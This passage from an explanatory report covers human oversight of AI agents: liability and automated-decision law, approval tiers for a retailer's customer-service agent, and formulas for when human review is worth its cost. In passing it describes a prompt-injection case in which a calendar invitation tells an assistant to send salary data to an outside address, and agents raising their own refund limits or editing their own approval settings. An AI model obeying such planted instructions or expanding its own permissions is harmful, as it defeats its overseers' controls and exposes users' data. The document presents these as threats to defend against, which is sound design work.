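However, the Act doesn't settle who compensates a victim or whom an employer may discipline. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. A new Product Liability Directive covers products sold from December 9, 2026. It makes software producers liable for defects that cause injury, property damage or loss of data, but it doesn't cover a wrongly refused loan.

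As the critics say, Article 14 doesn't stop an employer from blaming the overseer, but it doesn't require that either. Courts haven't ruled on how it works because it isn't yet in force. Meanwhile, a deployer can record how many cases each reviewer had, what information they saw and how long they had to decide. If the retailer sends 1,000 cases a day to staff who can handle 200, its managers are responsible for most of the fraud that gets through.

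### California's rules on automated decisions

California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decision-making in September 2025, and businesses already using the technology must comply from January 1, 2027. The rules apply to larger businesses that fall under the state's privacy law. They cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a "significant decision", meaning one about financial or lending services, housing, education, work or health care.

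A business must notify people before using such software, let them opt out, and explain on request how it reached a decision. In many cases it need not offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to change the result. As under the GDPR, real human involvement can exempt a decision from the rules. The person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the power to decide differently.

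California's regulator narrowed the rules before adopting them. Earlier drafts also covered software that strongly influenced a human decision, and decisions about access to essential goods such as groceries. A company whose employees rely heavily on a score may therefore fall outside California's rules but, because of the SCHUFA ruling, within Article 22 of the GDPR.

### A customer's right to undo an error

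The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted in some form. It recognizes contracts made by an "electronic agent", a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, so a retailer can't get out of a sale just because no employee saw it.

Section 10 of the model law protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent. Suppose a customer wants one $30 lamp but types 11, and the retailer's agent charges $330 without asking for confirmation. The customer can undo the order if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. To do so, they must notify the retailer promptly after discovering the mistake, take reasonable steps to return the lamps, and not have used or benefited from them. The retailer can't remove this right in its terms of service.

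A confirmation page showing "11 lamps, $330" with a button to change the order would normally be enough. The customer has to be able to check the order, so sending it to the retailer's own staff would help only if they gave the customer that chance.

The rule doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes. If the agent offers a lamp for $3 or refunds $400 instead of $40, the retailer has to rely on ordinary contract law. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites the case of Air Canada, which was liable after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a fare. It is also unclear whether the rule protects a customer whose own AI agent typed 11, since the rule refers to an error made by the individual.

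### Which of the retailer's actions the law might catch

A deployer needs a list of what its agent does before it can apply any of these laws. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, recommend listing the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. They conclude that a customer-service agent that issues refunds is not normally high-risk under the AI Act but becomes high-risk if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions. The table adds installment plans, which the retailer might later ask its agent to approve.

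| Action | GDPR Article 22 | EU AI Act | California's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record lookups | Unlikely, as the agent decides nothing about the customer | Not high-risk | Not covered |
| Refunds | Possible if the agent refuses money the customer is legally owed | Not normally high-risk | Probably not covered |
| Address changes | Possible if a fraud score locks the customer out | Not normally high-risk | Probably not covered |
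| Account closures | Likely if the agent ends a contract against the customer's wishes | Not normally high-risk | Probably not covered, unless the account provides credit |
| Installment plans | Likely if the agent refuses credit | High-risk if the agent assesses creditworthiness | Covered |

None of these questions depends on the amount of money involved. An agent that assesses someone's creditworthiness for a $60 pair of shoes has the same high-risk purpose as one that does so for a $60,000 loan. Refusing a $15 refund can deny a customer a legal right, while a $5,000 refund to a company may not involve a decision about an individual. The retailer can still use its $100 refund limit to choose which refunds staff check for mistakes, but not to decide which customers have a right to human involvement.

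The retailer should set aside staff for legally required reviews before allocating the rest of its review capacity. Suppose 20 of the 100 daily account closures are the retailer's own decision, and a person has to consider each one. Suppose also that the agent refuses 300 refund requests a day under the contract exception, and one in ten of those customers asks for a person. These cases take up 50 of the day's 200 reviews, which leaves 150 for the retailer to allocate by risk and cost.

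## Sorting an agent's actions into approval tiers

Once a deployer has set aside the decisions that legally require a person, it has to sort the remaining actions into approval tiers. Published schemes use different labels, but most sort actions by some combination of six features.

### Six features that affect the tier

The severity of a mistake depends on where the agent works as well as what it does. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts an agent that carries out financial transactions with one that summarizes internal meetings. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also takes into account how many people an agent's actions can affect. A wrong price on a website is more serious than the same error in one customer's basket because it reaches every customer.

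An action is reversible if someone can fully undo its effects, with little effort or expense, before they harm anyone. Reversibility matters because it determines how many chances people get to prevent harm. If an agent books a meeting on the wrong day, anyone who notices can move it. If it sends a confidential email to the wrong company, people could have prevented the harm only by reviewing the email before it was sent. IMDA points out that even a change to a database may be hard to reverse if it triggers an obligation, such as a contract or a sale.

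Effects on third parties matter because those people didn't choose to use the agent and often don't know it exists. They can't watch for its mistakes, and the deployer usually can't access their systems to correct one.

Sensitive data makes an action riskier even when the agent changes nothing, because nobody can undo a disclosure. Anthropic's study of agent use, described below, had a model score the risk of groups of similar actions from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6.

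An agent needs authorization even for actions that could do little harm, and that authorization depends partly on whether the user asked for the action. Sometimes the instruction comes instead from something the agent has read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a user who asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings. One invitation contains a line telling the assistant to send salary information to an outside address. A system that compares each action with the original request would block that action without recognizing the line as an attack, because the user authorized only reading the calendar.

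Finally, an action may change the agent's own permissions. If the retailer's agent raises its refund limit from $100 to $1,000, no money moves, so a rule based on amounts would let the change through. Every later refund would then be checked less strictly. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system of coding agents for scientific work. An agent can freely edit files in the user's project folders but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, partly because the agent's own configuration file is there.

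### Where the features conflict

An action can be severe but easy to undo. Suppose the retailer's agent switches off the online checkout by mistake. Staff can switch it back on in a minute, but if they take three hours to notice, the store loses three hours of sales. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes a level of autonomy at which an agent may act without approval if its action can be reversed to the previous step. Switching off the checkout might pass that test, but it fails the stricter definition above because the harm occurs before staff reverse the action. A deployer has to consider whether anyone will notice a mistake in time, as well as whether it can be undone.

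The opposite case is an irreversible action that nobody would want to undo, such as sending a customer a thank-you note. If irreversibility alone triggers escalation, agents will send reviewers many such actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) therefore classifies actions by both reversibility and impact.

The common practice of letting agents read anything without asking is risky when some of the data is sensitive. Reading can't damage a record, but it gives the agent information that it may later disclose. *Authorization Architectures* gives the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, under rules that permit each step on its own. An assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts could also combine them to work out relationships that no single source reveals. One remedy is to let the agent read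 freely but require approval for outgoing messages once it has opened something sensitive.

A user's request can also conflict with other people's interests. If a sales manager asks an agent to email the customer list to a marketing firm, the request is explicit, but the customers haven't agreed to it. A request should move an action into a more permissive tier only if the user has the right to make that decision.

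Requests to change the agent's own permissions are the hardest case. A user who is tired of approval prompts may tell the agent to edit its settings so that it stops asking. The user may be entitled to make that change, but the same request could come from an instruction hidden on a web page, and the agent might not be able to tell the two apart. It is safer for the user to change the setting directly, through a control the agent can't reach.

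### What the main proposals recommend

IMDA published the first version of its framework in January 2026 and revised it in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It recommends that organizations require human approval in four situations:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in health care
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
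- unusual behavior, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- cases that users choose for themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount

The framework lets the user or deployer set that amount. The May version added system complexity and reliance on outside suppliers to the factors organizations should consider when assessing risk. It also recommended tracking how often reviewers reject an action and how quickly they respond. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported that in October a minister told Parliament the government was strengthening its frameworks again to account for more autonomous agents. Official advice to the public is simpler. People with a personal agent should make it ask before it deletes or shares any file, according to Lee's *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI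 agent autonomy* (2026).

The framework includes a worked example from Dayos, a company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60 percent of requests alone, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, it proposes a fix and waits for an engineer. It doesn't touch the remaining 10 percent, which include security and permission changes.

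If nobody can review an action in time, a deployer could either let the agent act alone or forbid the action. The choice should depend on how severe the consequences could be. The retailer can accept unreviewed $10 refunds, but it shouldn't let an agent change its own access rights just because no reviewer is available.

More than 100 scientists, developers and officials reached an international consensus on managing agents after meeting in Singapore in 2026. They recommended putting human decisions at defined points in an agent's work, according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. They accepted several kinds of oversight besides approval in advance, including live monitoring and reviewing actions in batches. They also wanted agents to be given more freedom as they proved reliable.

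AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has described a similar system on its architecture blog. The system gives an agent one of four levels of autonomy based on the agent's record. A good record is useful evidence only for similar work. An agent that has handled 50,000 small refunds correctly may never have faced a forged receipt for a $900 television. A new model or tool can also make the old record irrelevant.

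Amazon's guidance for its cloud customers sorts the actions themselves. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sets out three tiers:

- Autonomous: the action is low-risk and reversible, so the agent takes it alone.
- Notify: the action is medium-risk, so the agent takes it and tells an operator.
- Approve: the action is high-risk or irreversible, so the agent waits for explicit approval.

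If no reviewer answers in time, the system should pass the request to someone else or fall back to a safe default. Otherwise the agent could wait forever.

AWS's companion page on security, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, is stricter. Its suggested baseline lets an agent read without approval but requires one reviewer even for low-risk writes, meaning actions that change something. It calls for stricter approval of financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. The retailer's refunds, address changes and closures are all writes, so this baseline would send staff 4,000 requests a day, 20 times what they can handle. Under the three-tier scheme, many of these actions could go ahead with only a notification or without one.

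*Authorization Architectures*, a review published in September 2026, also proposes three tiers but relies on software in the middle one. For low-risk reads, the agent uses narrow credentials and the system logs the agent's actions. For medium-risk operations, the service that receives the request checks whether the agent and the user are entitled to make it. High-risk actions go back to the person who delegated the task. The software check takes less human attention than notifying an operator, but the service often receives only a valid credential from the agent, without the user's original request.

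| Proposal | What sends an action to a person | What happens in the middle | Numerical cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | High stakes, irreversibility, unusual behavior or a user's own rule | Left to the deployer | None |
| AWS, three tiers | High risk or irreversibility | Agent acts and notifies an operator | None |
| AWS, security baseline | Any write, with stricter approval for higher-risk ones | One reviewer approves | None |
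| *Authorization Architectures* | Outside messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments | The receiving service checks the request | None |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | High risk, high cost or irreversibility | User can cancel for a short time, such as 30 seconds | 30 seconds is only an example |

None of these proposals gives an amount of money or a probability of harm above which an agent must ask for approval. That is reasonable, since $100 means little to a bank and a lot to many of its customers. But two companies could follow the same guidance, set limits of $50 and $50,000, and both say they escalate high-risk payments. An auditor couldn't tell from the guidance alone which limit is too high, and would have to examine how each company chose its number.

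### How many actions are irreversible

A study Anthropic published in February 2026 helps estimate how much work a rule based on reversibility would create. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (individual requests by an agent to use a tool) from customers who build products on its models. Its model Claude then used the context around each call to rate the risk and the agent's independence from 1 to 10, and to judge whether the action was reversible and whether a person was involved.

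Only 0.8 percent of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement.

At the retailer's price of $2 a review, checking the whole sample would cost about $2 million, while checking only the roughly 8,000 calls that appeared irreversible would cost about $16,000. This difference is a strong argument for sorting actions before reviewing them. If the same share of the retailer's 10,000 daily actions appeared irreversible, 0.8 percent, it would have 80 to review each day, well within its capacity.

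But the retailer shouldn't expect that rate. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents often read files and make reversible edits. At the retailer, refunds make up 30 percent of the agent's actions, and money sent to a fraudster is hard to recover. The sample also gives extra weight to tasks that need many calls. An agent that makes 200 file edits and sends one email contributes 200 reversible calls and one irreversible call, although the email may matter most.

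The 0.8 percent figure is also sensitive to small classification errors. If a classifier found all 80 irreversible actions among 10,000 but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others, it would add about 99 false alarms, which would make up more than half of the review queue. Anthropic's privacy rules prevented it from inspecting the data by hand, though it checked the classifications against internal data where it could. It found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share of calls with a person involved is probably lower than estimated. Anthropic also judged each call in isolation, which would miss harm from a series of reversible steps.

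Anthropic argues against requiring a person to approve every action, partly because experienced users supervise differently. New Claude Code users let it run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to replace some approvals with watching and stepping in. This can work for a programmer who follows a long task on screen. At the retailer, a refund takes a second and nobody is watching, so the check has to come before the payment or during a delay that the retailer builds in.

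### Actions to escalate or bar at any size

A deployer should require approval for some kinds of action, or ban them, regardless of the amount involved. One kind is a change to the agent's own permissions, because the harm comes from later actions and the size of the change does not indicate how much harm will follow. Another is the disclosure of sensitive data, since one leaked password can expose thousands of records. A third is any rare but disastrous action, such as deleting the customer database. The retailer could not accept even one such mistake, and it would need years of records to estimate how often its agent makes them.

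Fixed categories also prevent splitting, because a ban on sending any customer records to outsiders leaves no small amount to repeat.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework* puts such bans first. The system blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then approves anything on a list of permitted ones, and sends the rest, including actions nobody anticipated, to a person. If the retailer forbids refunds to employees' cards and permits refunds under $100, a $15 refund to an employee's card would match both rules, and the system would block it. IMDA instead recommends blocking new kinds of action until the deployer has a policy for them, which is safer but could stop legitimate work.

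Long lists of high-risk actions can recreate the flood of requests that the tiers were meant to prevent. The list in *Authorization Architectures* includes payments and deletions. Applied literally, it would require the retailer's staff to approve all 3,000 refunds and 100 closures each day. If the agent also emails a confirmation after each refund and address change, the rule on outside messages would add 3,900 requests a day.

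Narrower categories can remove much of this work. The retailer could exempt standard confirmations to the customer's existing email address while still escalating messages the agent writes to anyone else. But each exemption is another rule to maintain. *A Two-Dimensional Framework* describes a tradeoff in which broad classes block safe actions and very fine ones make classification itself a burden.

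A deployer can also grant standing approval for a specific pattern of action. AWS recommends limiting each grant to a particular command, resource or set of values, excluding the highest-risk actions, and making every grant revocable. A deployer following that advice might pre-approve refunds of up to $100 to the original card for items the warehouse has received, but not all refunds, because that would remove oversight from the whole class. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, remembers a user's approval of a command for later use but asks again if a similar command looks suspicious, according to a case study in IMDA's framework.

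*The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests learning from the user's behavior which actions need no approval, so that an agent stops asking about web searches if the user always approves them. This is sensible for web searches, but an agent handling payments could learn to stop asking from a reviewer who is tired of requests and approves them all without reading.

A ban creates no approval requests, but somebody still has to do the work. Dayos's engineers handle all of the 10 percent of IT requests that its agent may not touch. If the retailer barred its agent from changing addresses, staff would have to make the 900 changes a day, which would probably take longer than approving them. Bans therefore suit actions that are rare or that the agent has no reason to take.

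### Tiers for the retailer's agent

The retailer can now sort its agent's four kinds of action. The table also includes the actions that it should bar.

| Action | Agent acts alone or reports | Agent asks first | Agent never does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record lookups, 6,000 a day | The customer in the conversation has passed an identity check | Staff need an unusual record to settle a dispute | Exporting records in bulk or showing full card numbers |
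| Refunds, 3,000 a day | Up to $100, within the returns policy and to the original card | Over $100, or to an employee, or after staff have refused the same request | Changing its own refund limit |
| Address changes, 900 a day | The agent notifies the customer's old contact details, and expensive orders wait two days | The email address or phone number changed recently, or an expensive order follows at once | Turning off the notification or the delay |
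| Account closures, 100 a day | The customer asked and confirmed, and can restore the account for 30 days | The account has an open order or unspent credit, or the retailer wants to close it | Permanently deleting an account before the 30 days are over |

An address change can be the first step in stealing from an account, though it looks like the least serious of the four because it costs nothing, alters one line in a database and takes staff seconds to reverse. A thief with a stolen password changes the delivery address, orders a $900 phone on the customer's saved card and collects the parcel. If the thief also changes the email address, the order confirmation and the password reset link go to the thief. Restoring the old address after the customer sees the charge won't recover the phone.

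Dayos puts password resets in its lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible. But if the person asking isn't the account's owner, resetting the password again can't undo what they read or sent in the meantime. A reset is therefore safe to automate only if the agent can reliably establish who is asking.

The retailer can't review all 900 address changes, and nearly all of them come from people who have moved. The two-day delay makes the dangerous ones reversible, because the real customer can respond to the notification before an expensive parcel leaves the warehouse. The 30-second window in *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suits a user who is watching the agent draft an email, but it wouldn't help a customer who is asleep. The drawback of the delay is that some honest customers will wait longer for a new phone.

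Suppose these rules send staff 60 refunds, 45 address changes and 15 customer-requested closures a day. The law requires another 50 reviews, including those of closures that the retailer itself wants to make, which brings the total to 170 of the 200 reviews available. The remaining 30 leave room for busy days and for actions that the rules don't cover. If a sale doubles the number of large refunds, staff won't be able to review everything, and the retailer will need to know which reviews prevent the most harm for the staff time they take.

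## Calculating when a human review is worth its cost

A review is worth its cost when the harm it prevents, on average, is greater than the cost of the staff time it takes. Calculating this requires four quantities: the probability that an action causes harm (*p*), the size of that harm (*L*), the cost of a review (*c*) and the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops, called the catch rate (*r*).

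### The rule with a perfect reviewer

Suppose a fraudulent address change costs $500, a review costs $2, and the reviewer stops every fraudulent change. The retailer has two choices:

- If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is *p* × $500.
- If the agent escalates, the cost is $2, whether or not the change is fraudulent.

Escalating is cheaper when *p* × $500 is more than $2, which means *p* is above 0.4 percent. In general, the agent should escalate when *p* × *L* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* ÷ *L*.

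The agent's confidence that an action is correct is 1 − *p*, so it should escalate when its confidence is below 1 − *c* ÷ *L*, which here is 99.6 percent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost, provided the agent estimates its own accuracy correctly. The proof compares the expected loss from acting with the cost of review on either side of the threshold. If the retailer lowered the threshold to 99 percent, the agent would start acting alone on changes with a 0.4 to 1 percent chance of fraud. Each of those changes has an expected loss of $2 to $5 but would cost only $2 to review. If the retailer raised the threshold to 99.9 percent, it would pay $2 each to review changes with expected losses of 50 cents to $2.

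A biased accuracy estimate has the same effect as a misplaced threshold. If the agent overestimates its accuracy by half a percentage point, it will act alone whenever its true accuracy is above 99.1 percent, accepting expected losses of up to $4.50 to avoid a $2 review.

A language model may misapply the rule even with the right numbers. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as escalating, it made the cheaper choice 75.8 percent of the time with minimal reasoning and 87.1 percent with more reasoning. Ordinary software can do the same arithmetic without mistakes.

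### Where the rule comes from

Chow derived an early version in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. If an error costs 1 and declining costs 0.2, a system answering a yes-or-no question should say yes when the probability of yes is above 80 percent, say no when it is below 20 percent, and decline in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need the exact probability. It should say yes at both 88 and 96 percent, because both are above 80. Similarly, the retailer only needs to know whether an address change is above or below 0.4 percent.

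*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of methods that let a model decline to make a prediction, notes that declining must cost less than an error. Otherwise, declining is never worth its cost, however likely the error is.

In Chow's simplest case, every error costs the same. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, showed how to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost when costs differ between errors and between cases. For example, it can make sense to refuse a large card payment even if it is probably legitimate. Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, applied this to bank transfers. If investigating a transfer costs €10, a €1,000 transfer with a 10 percent chance of fraud is worth investigating because its expected loss is €100. The break-even probability of fraud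 is 1 percent for that transfer but 10 percent for a €100 transfer. A deployer that escalates every action above a single risk score, whatever the amount, will therefore review too many small actions and too few large ones.

### When reviewers miss some of the harm

A real reviewer stops only some harmful actions, so the retailer pays for the review and still bears the harm that gets through. A review pays when:

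- *p* × *L* > *c* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*
- which simplifies to *p* × *r* × *L* > *c*
- so the break-even probability is *c* ÷ (*r* × *L*)

If reviewers catch every harmful action, a $2 review that could prevent a $500 harm breaks even when the probability of harm is 0.4 percent. In an experiment by Anthropic, people caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. At that rate, the break-even probability rises to 2 ÷ (0.136 × 500), or about 2.9 percent, the same as if a perfect reviewer charged $14.71.

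Under the formula, the retailer should escalate less when its reviewers are worse, but that doesn't make the unreviewed actions any safer. An address change with a 1 percent chance of fraud has an expected loss of $5. For $2, a perfect reviewer would save the full $5, while the weaker one would save 68 cents. The retailer then has reason to improve its reviews or change what the agent may do.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, assumes that a field in a document has a fixed chance of being wrong after a person checks it, whatever the chance was before. If that fixed chance is 0.5 percent and *c* ÷ *L* is 0.4 percent, a review is worth its cost only when the field is more than 0.9 percent likely to be wrong. If the field is less than 0.5 percent likely to be wrong, the review makes it less reliable.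 The fixed chance suits staff who retype or correct a figure, while the catch rate suits staff who only approve or refuse it.

The catch rate may also fall as the number of reviews rises. Turan simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, after which the catch rate drops by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 percent. When that number was 50, escalating all 125 test actions let 39 percent of the dangerous ones through, while escalating 72 percent of the actions let 22 percent through. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue instead of measuring it in people, so only the direction of the result is informative.

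A smaller drop in the catch rate can still matter. Suppose staff review 200 actions with an average expected loss of $10 and catch 60 percent of the harm, which averts $1,200. The retailer then adds 50 reviews of actions with an expected loss of $4 each, and the catch rate across all 250 falls to 50 percent. The reviews now avert $1,100 and cost $100 more than before.

### Delay and wrongly stopped actions

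A review holds up harmless actions too, and the reviewer will refuse some of them. Let *d* be the cost of the delay, *f* the share of harmless actions the reviewer wrongly refuses, and *G* the cost of refusing one. A review then pays when:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G*

The break-even probability is (*c* + *d* + *f* × *G*) ÷ (*r* × *L* + *f* × *G*). In a credit card example, Elkan puts the cost of annoying a customer by refusing a legitimate purchase at $20. If the retailer uses that figure, values the delay at $1 and finds that its staff wrongly refuse 5 percent of harmless requests, the break-even probability doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 percent for staff who catch all fraud. For staff who catch 13.6 percent of fraud, it is 5.8 percent.

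The retailer could also have the agent refuse a suspicious request without asking anyone, where the law allows. The table gives the average cost of each option.

| Chance of fraud | Agent acts | Staff review, catching 13.6% | Staff review, catching 100% | Agent refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5.00 | $8.31 | $3.99 | $19.80 |
| 4% | $20.00 | $21.24 | $3.96 | $19.20 |
| 10% | $50.00 | $47.10 | $3.90 | $18.00 |

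With perfect staff, a review is the cheapest option when the chance of fraud is between 0.8 and about 84 percent. With the weaker staff, a review is never the cheapest option, so the agent should act if the chance of fraud is below about 3.8 percent and refuse if it is higher.

Doctors face the same three-way choice when they decide whether to treat a patient at once, test first or do neither. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give a formula for when a tuberculosis test becomes worthwhile, which matches the one above with *c* and *d* set to zero. In a South African study of patients with HIV, they report, testing a stable hospital patient made sense when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2 and 97 percent. For an unstable patient, the range was 0.08 to 23 percent, because missing the disease would be far more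 dangerous. Higher stakes therefore lower both the probability at which a check becomes worthwhile and the probability at which acting without one is justified.

Whoever fills in these costs should measure them all from the same baseline. Elkan criticizes a German credit dataset that assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good borrower and 0 to refusing a bad one. The bank lends nothing in either case, so both refusals should have the same value. The profit from a good borrower should be counted when the bank approves the loan. The retailer would make a similar mistake if it counted $30 of profit as a gain when a sale went through and also as a loss when it refused one.

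### Choosing reviews when staff are short

The formula may justify more reviews than staff can do. *A new perspective on classification* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) proves that an organization with limited staff should take cases in order of expected payoff, even if it doesn't know exactly how many people will be available. Suppose one review slot is certain and another has a 50 percent chance of being free. One review would avert $27 in losses and another $3. Putting the $27 case in the certain slot averts $28.50 on average, while the reverse averts $16.50. Any longer list that isn't in order of payoff has a smaller payoff ahead of a larger one, and swapping the two never lowers the average loss averted.

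The proof assumes that each case takes one slot. If reviews take different amounts of time, the retailer should rank them by the loss they avert per minute, which is *p* × *r* × *L* divided by the minutes needed. When reviews are short and the working day is long, this ranking falls short of the best possible selection by less than the value of one review.

Suppose a sale doubles the refunds that the retailer's rules send to staff, from 60 to 120. With 45 address changes and 15 closures, that makes 180 cases, but staff can review only 150 of them in addition to the 50 reviews required by law. At an average of four minutes each, those 150 reviews take 600 minutes of staff time, which costs 50 cents a minute. For the table, we assume that staff catch 60 percent of harmful actions.

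| Case | Number | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Loss averted per review | Minutes | Loss averted per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address change, then an expensive order | 25 | 5% | $900 | $27.00 | 6 | $4.50 |
| Address change after a new email or phone number | 20 | 4% | $500 | $12.00 | 5 | $2.40 |
| Refund over $300 | 30 | 3% | $400 | $7.20 | 4 | $1.80 |
| Closure with an open order or credit | 15 | 4% | $125 | $3.00 | 2 | $1.50 |
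| Refund to an employee, or refused before | 20 | 10% | $80 | $4.80 | 4 | $1.20 |
| Refund of $100 to $300 | 70 | 2% | $200 | $2.40 | 3 | $0.80 |

The first five groups use 480 minutes. The other 120 minutes cover 40 of the smaller refunds, and the remaining 30 go ahead unreviewed. Ranking by probability alone would have put refunds to employees first, although they involve small sums.

Each excluded review would have prevented $2.40 in losses for $1.50 of staff time. Reviewing all 30 would cost $45 and prevent $72 in losses, so the retailer should pay for another 90 minutes of staff time if it's available. If staff instead took cases in the order they arrived, the retailer would expect to lose about $188 that reviews could have prevented. Because cases arrive one at a time, staff can't rank the whole day's work in advance. They could use 80 cents of prevented losses per minute of review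 as a provisional cut-off and adjust it as the queue grows or shrinks.

These results depend heavily on the catch rate. At 13.6 percent, only reviews of the two groups of address changes would prevent more in losses than they cost, and the other 135 of the 180 reviews would lose money.

The retailer can also make reviews faster. If a screen showing the order history and the returned parcel cut the review time for each smaller refund to 90 seconds, staff could review all 70 in the 120 minutes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort, so the catch rate might improve too. If staff still can't keep up with the queue, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers.

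Reviewers also differ in skill. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) argues that a fraud analyst who outperforms the rest of the team at everything should take the cases that colleagues are most likely to get wrong, since nobody can take every case. Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, tested software that predicts each analyst's errors and assigns cases within their workload limits. In tests with simulated analysts, it cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 percent compared with other methods.

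### When nobody knows the probability

The formula needs a true probability, and a risk score may not be one. Höppner and colleagues warn that a score that only ranks transfers from most to least suspicious isn't enough for their threshold. Many fraud models are also trained on data in which fraud is much more common than in real life, which Elkan shows how to correct for. If half the training cases were fraudulent but only 1 percent of real ones are, a score of 90 percent corresponds to a probability of about 8 percent.

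*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites findings that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off. Ranking cases is less sensitive to these errors, because the order can be right even when every probability is too high. This helps when the cases all involve the same kind of action, but if the retailer overestimates fraud in refunds and underestimates it in address changes, it will still send its staff to the wrong cases.

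Past reviews can also mislead. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* points out that a company learns whether a purchase was fraudulent only if it lets the purchase go through. So if the retailer's staff refuse 5 percent of address changes, the retailer still doesn't know whether 5 percent were fraudulent.

By Lonkar's formula, the retailer would need to check about 750 address changes and find no fraud to be 95 percent confident that the fraud rate is below the 0.4 percent break-even point. It would need to check more if fraud comes in bursts from one criminal group.

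The probability of harm may also change during a task. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) studied records of coding agents and found that taking earlier errors into account improved their predictions of later ones. Their analysis was exploratory and relied on provisional labels. If the pattern holds for the retailer's agent, an action that usually has a 0.3 percent chance of harm might not normally need a review, but might need one just after the agent has misread the customer's record.

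### Rare losses that dominate the average

Suppose the agent runs a maintenance command with a one-in-10-million chance of destroying the customer database, which would cost $5 million. The expected loss is 50 cents, so a $2 review isn't worth its cost. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is $5 and the review is worth its cost. The retailer will never have enough data to tell these two probabilities apart.

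Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a very low risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the retailer's analysis is flawed, and that the true risk is one in 10,000 if it is. That possibility adds one in a million to the risk, ten times the original estimate. The expected loss rises from 50 cents to about $5.50.

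Refusing to use rough numbers doesn't solve the problem. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, argues that risk managers often have only imprecise and disputed probabilities, and that doing nothing is also a choice. It also considers the objection that if we act on tiny probabilities, someone could rule out almost anything by claiming that the possible disaster is big enough. The retailer's formula has this weakness, because anyone who raises the estimated loss from $5 million to $500 million can justify spending a hundred times as much on reviews.

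The expected loss also doesn't show whether the company could survive the actual loss. A 1 percent chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of only $10,000, but losing the $1 million could bankrupt a small retailer.

### Harm to other people, and harm without a price

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model includes only the costs borne by the person delegating the work. A deployer that uses the formula this way will ignore harm to everyone else. Suppose a stolen parcel costs the retailer $100 in staff time and the customer $900. With a perfect $2 review, the break-even probability is 2 percent if the retailer counts only its own loss, and 0.2 percent if it counts both. Elkan's bank counts the full amount of a fraudulent payment because it is liable for it. A deployer without that liability has to add the customer's loss to its own, or its threshold will be too high, by a factor of ten in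 the parcel example.

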